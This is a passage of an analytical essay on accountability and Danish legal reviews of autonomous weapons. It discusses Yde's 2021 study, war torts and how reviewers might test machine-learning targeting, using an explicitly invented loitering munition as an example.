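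Experts disagree about proportionality in a way that testing weapons would not settle. Boulanin and colleagues found two views among experts at a 2019 workshop. One was that technology is the only limit, so more sophisticated weapons would need less human control. The other was that the law requires value judgements from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, however good the weapon is. Yde, who sees human control as a means of complying with the attack rules, is closer to the first view. If the second view is right, a machine that weighed civilian lives as well as the best commander would still not satisfy the law. The Protocol's duties fall on people, but a person could conceivably fulfil them by choosing a machine they had good reason to trust.

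### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose a family moves back into the vacated building and the weapon kills them. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, argues that probably nobody would be held responsible in a case like this. A crime requires a mental state as well as an act, and a weapon has no intentions. Operators and commanders would be directly guilty only in the rare cases where a prosecutor could show they misused the weapon intending to commit a crime. Programmers and manufacturers might not even have foreseen what it did.

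Prosecutors can sometimes also rely on command responsibility, which makes a superior criminally liable for a subordinate's crime if the superior knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch thinks this would also fail, because a machine cannot commit the underlying crime, its commander may be unable to foresee or stop what it does, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Trabucco (2023), in *Folkeretten og dødbringende autonome våbensystemer* ("International law and lethal autonomous weapon systems"), a memo for Danish policymakers, likewise finds the doctrine hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Yde takes no position on it in her discussion of responsibility.

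The gap is probably narrower than Human Rights Watch suggests. Crootof explains in *War torts* (2016) that some war crimes require only recklessness, not intent. An operator who learns that the insurgents have left but lets the attack continue has made a culpable decision. A commander who sends a weapon over a crowded town for hours with no way to recall it may have made one too. Trabucco sees a risk of criminal liability even for officials involved in buying unreliable weapons. The hard cases are those in which everyone took reasonable care but the weapon still did something nobody expected. Crootof maintains that in such cases "no one can--or should--be held criminally liable".

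Yde concedes that the existing mechanisms for assigning responsibility are probably not ideal, but she thinks the debate has become more nuanced as people have come to better understand the human role in using autonomous weapons. She gives two main reasons why responsibility does not disappear. First, the states in the United Nations expert group have agreed that legal duties rest on states and the people who act for them, and that the weapons must always operate within a responsible chain of command and control. Second, individual criminal liability is only one kind of legal responsibility. State responsibility and product liability may supplement or replace it, depending on the circumstances.

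State responsibility is a more convincing alternative than product liability. It falls on the state whose forces carried out the attack, and Trabucco expects the use of autonomous weapons to increase the risk that states will incur it. Human Rights Watch points out that American law largely shields the armed forces and their contractors from product liability suits, and that victims would struggle to prove a defect in complex software. This evidence is about one country, though an important one for the arms trade. In the headquarters case there may be no defect to prove, because the weapon hit the building its users had chosen.

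### Compensation without a crime

Yde notes that several experts want a new international basis for liability that would also cover accidents. She considers Crootof's "war torts" the most serious proposal. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In *War Torts* (2015), a draft of the 2016 article, Crootof starts from the purpose of tort law, which is to deal with wrongful injuries that nobody intended, whereas criminal law identifies and punishes guilty people. Tort law took its modern form when the Industrial Revolution brought new machines, and Crootof expects autonomous weapons to prompt a similar development in international law. A claim would not require proof that a particular operator had a guilty mind.

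Human Rights Watch had already rejected compensation without fault as an answer to the gap. It argued that paying victims neither punishes those responsible for grave harm nor shows that justice has been done. This objection is fair if the aim is to condemn someone, but weaker if the aim is deterrence, since a government that had to pay for every unlawful strike would have a reason to buy better weapons and supervise them more closely. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that civil liability deters to some degree. Yde presents the new liability as a supplement to criminal law, so she does not have to choose between punishment and compensation.

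Introducing war torts for autonomous weapons would also raise the question of whether they should cover every other weapon. In a later article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) describes an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict as a whole, because nobody is liable for harm to civilians that is unintended and lawful. If the attackers had taken every feasible precaution and had good reason to believe that the insurgents were still in the building, the strike might well be lawful. International law would then give the family's surviving relatives no claim, even if a pilot had dropped the bomb.

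## The 2021 study: how Denmark should review autonomous weapons

A state can use a weapons review to look for many of these problems before it buys a weapon. Yde's 2021 study, a book of about a hundred pages, examines Denmark's review procedure and what Denmark would have to change to review autonomous weapons. Most of the book is doctrinal legal analysis, which works out how existing rules apply to new technology. But the recommendations also rest partly on assumptions about how growing autonomy will affect reviews, as Yde explains in the chapter on method.

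### From treaty to procedure

Denmark joined Additional Protocol I in 1982, the 19th state to take on the duty to review new weapons, but had no formal rules for doing so until 2018. In 2001 the defence ministry told the Danish Red Cross that no formal procedure existed and that the army, navy and air force each dealt with the matter when they acquired equipment. Netta Goussac wrote on the ICRC's blog in 2019 that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons the year before, and that fewer than 20 of them were known to have a formal review mechanism.

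The Danish rules are in a 2018 defence ministry circular, *Cirkulære om folkeretlig vurdering*. It makes the ministry's procurement agency responsible for most reviews, with help from lawyers at Defence Command and from the military health service. The agency must start each review as early as possible. No authority may sign a contract for a new weapon, or approve it for operations, without a document stating whether a review was necessary and what it found. Reviewers may consider another state's review or the manufacturer's information, but neither can replace their own assessment.

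In late 2018 the agency added an internal order that divides reviews into two levels. Level one covers things that carry or fire munitions, such as ships, aircraft and rifles, as well as munitions designed solely for use against equipment. Staff normally review these on paper at an annual meeting, where a technical unit presents the weapon and a military lawyer advises. Level two covers weapons designed to have a direct effect on people. These reviews go deeper, run alongside the purchase and may include tests.

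This division suits traditional weapons better than autonomous ones. A munition that searches for tanks on its own is designed for use against equipment, so it would start at level one, even though its worst error would be to mistake a bus for a tank. Officials can move a weapon to level two if it proves more problematic than they assumed, but a meeting is unlikely to reveal a fault in image recognition.

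Yde derives three possible results from the circular. A weapon may be lawful, unlawful or conditionally lawful, which means that some uses would break the law but forces can use it lawfully if they observe stated restrictions. She writes that the circular gives no guidance on outcomes, but its suggested title for the final document includes the labels "lawful", "unlawful" and "restriction", which supports her reading. The title also has a fourth label, "outside Article 36", for items that need no review. The agency must record any restrictions in the armed forces' management system so that they reach the soldiers who will use the weapon.

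The results are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Denmark has reviewed a particular autonomous weapon, or how strictly.

### How binding is the result?

Yde reads the circular as allowing Denmark to buy a weapon or put it into service only if the review finds it lawful or conditionally lawful. She contrasts this with Germany, Belgium and Norway, where the review's result is only advisory and someone such as the defence minister or the chief of defence can set it aside.

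She admits that the wording requires only a document recording the result, so a report labelled "unlawful" would satisfy it. Her reading is still more sensible, since a rule that made officials obtain a legal assessment and then let them ignore it would achieve little. But the circular does not specify what happens if the minister disagrees with the reviewers, so the contrast with the other three countries is less certain than she suggests. Overriding the reviewers could not make an unlawful weapon lawful in any of the four countries, but it matters who makes the final decision when the assessment is debatable, as it often will be if it depends on how much testing is enough.

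Denmark's official legal database still listed the 2018 circular as in force on 10 January 2026, although Forsvarsministeriet had committed to deciding by July 2023 whether to revise it. The procurement agency can amend the internal order at any time, however, so the two levels may have changed.

### What autonomy adds to a review

Yde's rule of thumb is that a review should cover every rule relevant to the attack functions a system performs. If the weapon itself distinguishes civilians from fighters or weighs civilian harm, the review should cover the rules on distinction and proportionality. A review of a rifle does not test whether it can tell civilians from fighters, because the person firing it does that. Yde cites Vestner and Rossi's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, which reaches the same conclusion for AI systems used in targeting.

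Precautions are harder to review in advance because they depend on the particular attack, and she leaves most of them to the commander. Reviewers should still check that an operator can stop an attack in progress. They should also examine how certain the system must be before it accepts a target, and how many sources must confirm the identification.

Reviews must also cover decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm but leaves the decision to a person. The Danish circular covers "means" of warfare, which it defines as objects that can directly affect Denmark's offensive or defensive capabilities without being weapons. Yde places such software in this category, even when it isn't built into a weapon. Goussac also thinks some of it needs review, if it forms part of a weapon system or of the way forces use one. Both positions make sense because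 people rely on this software when they make decisions. If an officer approves a strike because a program estimated two civilian deaths, the quality of that decision depends on the estimate.

It is also hard to decide which components belong to the weapon. Yde imagines a weapon that compares its own sensor data with satellite photographs and radar images from outside databases. Under the circular, a weapon system includes whatever components are necessary to use the weapon, so the review should cover a database if the weapon cannot find targets without it. Equipment that only improves the attack may need its own review as a "means". Yde would test everything together, because separate tests would not show how the whole system performs. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group, has since used similar language, provisionally describing an autonomous weapon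 as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. That wording confirms that reviewers should look beyond the munition, but does not specify how far. Neither definition addresses a database that analysts update every day after the review is over.

Software that keeps learning creates a similar problem inside the weapon. A modified weapon counts as new, and needs another review, if the change affects its offensive functions. Yde uses an example from the lawyers Farrant and Ford, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a GPS-guided one. A mechanic fits the kit on a known date, but a learning system may change a little with each mission, and nobody can inspect its workings to tell when the changes have become important. Goussac concludes that if a weapon learns after activation, the earlier review would in effect become invalid on deployment.

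Yde proposes systematic monitoring of such systems or, if that is technically impossible, tests at fixed intervals. Denmark's wording may be an obstacle, because the circular defines a modification as a change that can affect the weapon's "design purpose", the specific purpose its makers built it for. A munition that has gradually become worse at recognising tanks still has the purpose of destroying tanks, so its decline might not count as a modification. Yde avoids this result by reading the duty in line with the legal literature, which looks at how the weapon performs, but a revised circular could make performance the test. Forces could also avoid much of the problem by switching off learning in the field and treating each software update as a modification to assess.

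### A third level

To make sure these questions come up, Yde suggests a third review level for every weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, however simple its decision process. This level would also cover AI-based decision-support systems that help choose targets or estimate civilian harm, if attack decisions rest on their output. Placing a weapon at this level would let the agency know from the start that it needs to bring in technical experts and plan the tests, without implying that the weapon is unlawful.

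Her broad definition is an advantage here because officials would not have to argue about whether a product is "really" autonomous, and a manufacturer could not escape scrutiny by calling it automated. The tank-hunting munition would go straight to level three, as would the software behind a weapon whose operator formally approves each strike but relies on the machine's choice.

The drawback is extra work on weapons that lawyers already understand well, such as ship-defence guns. That seems acceptable if reviewers can finish the easy cases quickly. But a third level would achieve little if the agency created it without hiring anyone who could question a manufacturer's test results.

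### Seven questions for an imaginary munition

Yde ends her analysis of the criteria with a checklist of seven questions. To illustrate how they might work, suppose Denmark wants to buy a small flying munition that circles for up to half an hour, searches for armoured vehicles with a camera and a trained recognition model, and dives on one. An operator watches over a radio link and can break off the attack. The munition and all the findings below are invented.

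1. Does a specific rule ban or restrict this type of weapon? The reviewers find none.
2. Can forces direct it at specific military objectives in its ordinary, intended use? Yes. In open country it finds armoured vehicles and leaves other objects alone.
3. Would the warhead cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment? No. It is a small explosive charge of a familiar kind.
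4. Since it selects targets itself, can it follow the attack rules reliably enough? Only in some places. In villages it sometimes takes excavators for armoured vehicles, and it cannot estimate how many civilians are near a target.
5. Where human control is necessary during the attack, does the system allow it? Yes, while the link works. But an operator who supervises more than two munitions at once reacts too late.
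6. Do any operational risks or weaknesses affect lawful use? Jamming can cut the link. The manufacturer offers a setting that makes the munition abandon its attack when this happens.
7. Is it clear who is responsible for what? Not yet. The manual must name who sets the search area and who supervises.

The result is that the munition is conditionally lawful. Forces may use it only against armoured vehicles, in open country where planners have established that there are no civilians. The abandon-attack setting must be switched on, and there may be no more than two munitions per operator. A software update that affects target recognition requires a new assessment.

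The first three questions would apply to almost any weapon. The restrictions come from the other four, mainly those on the attack rules and human control. Yde considers the last question useful but not required by Article 36. Her list is shorter than the one Dustin Lewis published on the ICRC blog in 2019, which had 16 elements for states to consider. Reviewers cannot apply the fourth question mechanically, because it refers to "a sufficient degree of reliability" without giving a figure.

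### How reliable is reliable enough?

Yde expects a weapon aimed at people to be more reliable than one aimed at objects, and an unsupervised weapon to be more reliable than a supervised one. She does not set a minimum figure for reliability, and neither does the law. Requiring zero failures would rule out every weapon, because none works every time, and a single percentage for all weapons would ignore how different their failures are.

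The review covers only failures that affect lawful use. If the imaginary munition overlooks a tank and flies on, that is a problem for its user but not a legal one. The reviewers would need to consider the risk that it dives on an excavator with a driver inside.

Her main guide for reviewers is a comparison between the autonomous weapon and the alternative, such as the weapon it would replace. If the new weapon recognises targets much less accurately than the old one in similar situations, it is hard to argue that the new one is reliable enough. Reviewers can measure this difference. If the old weapon is a missile, a fair comparison includes its trained gunner, who made the choice that software now makes. The comparison is less helpful if the old weapon was poor or if nothing did the job before.

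Yde also allows that new military advantages, such as the ability to strike behind enemy lines without risking soldiers, might justify lower reliability. This is the least convincing part of her account. Proportionality depends on the advantage of a particular attack, not on a weapon's general usefulness. Usefulness also cannot excuse failing to tell a tank from an excavator. The argument works better if she means only that commanders may accept more accidental harm in an attack that achieves more.

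### What 300 clean tests prove

Reviewers have to measure a weapon's reliability, and Yde sees no substitute for testing when the weapon uses machine learning. She cites the lawyer Hughes, who compares reading such a system's code to performing an autopsy on a brain, which reveals millions of neurons but none of the person's memories.

Yde doesn't set a required number of tests and accepts that no number brings certainty. For example, if the munition passed 300 independent tests without a mistake, the testers could rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a munition with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing them all. At that rate, a force that launched 1,000 munitions should expect about ten failures. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake.

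Even this holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Three hundred successes in summer fields reveal little about how a system will perform in snow, in smoke or on a village street. The tests must also be independent, so 300 passes over the same parked tank would not count as 300 tests. An enemy will also look for conditions the testers did not think of. Yde mentions camouflage, which an enemy can lawfully use to defeat a recognition system.

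She therefore considers the quality of tests at least as important as their number. Computer simulation makes it possible to run a very large number of tests, but a simulated village contains only what its programmers put there, so she agrees with Hughes that real-world trials are also needed. The tests should cover the complete system, and she suggests including the operator, for instance to find out how many munitions one person can supervise.

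Goussac doubts that the usual testing can show reviewers how an autonomous weapon will perform in the field. If they cannot foresee this, they cannot make the determination that Article 36 requires. Machine learning makes the weapon itself unpredictable, no one can simulate its changing surroundings in advance, and its training data may contain hidden assumptions about where forces will use it.

Yde replies that reviewers do not need to understand how a system reaches its decisions if tests show how it behaves. Where tests can show this, she finds it hard to see a legal basis for claiming that opacity makes an adequate review impossible. Her argument is persuasive, because armies already judge soldiers by how they perform in training without being able to read their minds.

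It is a weaker answer to the point about surroundings. Goussac questions whether testing can provide the knowledge, and a system that behaves well in every test may still meet a situation that none of the tests resembled. In his memo on the study, Yde concedes great uncertainty about how to test these weapons, by what standards and how extensively. But the two agree more than the exchange suggests, because Goussac calls for new testing standards and still regards reviews as critical.

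A conditional approval can close part of the gap by limiting the weapon to the conditions in which it passed. This shifts some of the burden to the commander, who must recognise when the real conditions differ from the tested ones. That is easy when the difference is between open country and a village, but much harder if the recognition model depends on something no person would notice, such as the angle of the light.

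### Recommendations and the Danish response

Yde expects testing to become the greatest challenge for Danish reviews, and most of her recommendations concern the expertise it requires. The agency currently assembles a team for each review, which is flexible, but members may never use what they learned again. She wants Denmark to evaluate this arrangement and consider a standing committee with members from all relevant fields. She also recommends the special procedure for autonomous weapons, more Danish testing expertise, and closer cooperation with other states and the defence industry.

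Cooperation makes sense for a small country that cannot afford every test facility. The industry knows its products best, and combining its tests with those for the review would save money. But manufacturers want their weapons to pass, and much of the information is classified. The circular's rule that outside information cannot replace Denmark's own assessment is a useful safeguard, provided the agency has people who can find the weak points in a manufacturer's data.

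In 2021 she saw no need to do everything at once, because she expected many of the difficulties to emerge over years and decades. AI-driven weapons have spread since then, and that timetable now looks too slow.

The public record contains little direct response to the study. The circular still has no special procedure for autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Carsten Bach, a member of parliament for Liberal Alliance, asked Forsvarsministeriet (2025) to explain any formal or informal rules on keeping a human in the loop when weapons fire, and how the procurement agency applies them when it buys equipment. He was especially interested in AI-driven target selection and autonomous firing from armoured vehicles. Denmark was also among the states behind a working paper on the "human element", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. This fits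 Yde's wish for a more active Danish role, but does not show that her study prompted Denmark's involvement.

International work on reviews has moved in the direction she recommended. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting on such reviews, which the Australian government convened in Geneva with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano (2025) look for lessons in reviews of cyber weapons, which also consist of software that changes after its first approval. They use these lessons to work out which AI tools should be reviewed and when a tool that learns should be reviewed again. Yde had described both problems in 2021 but could not give exact rules for either.
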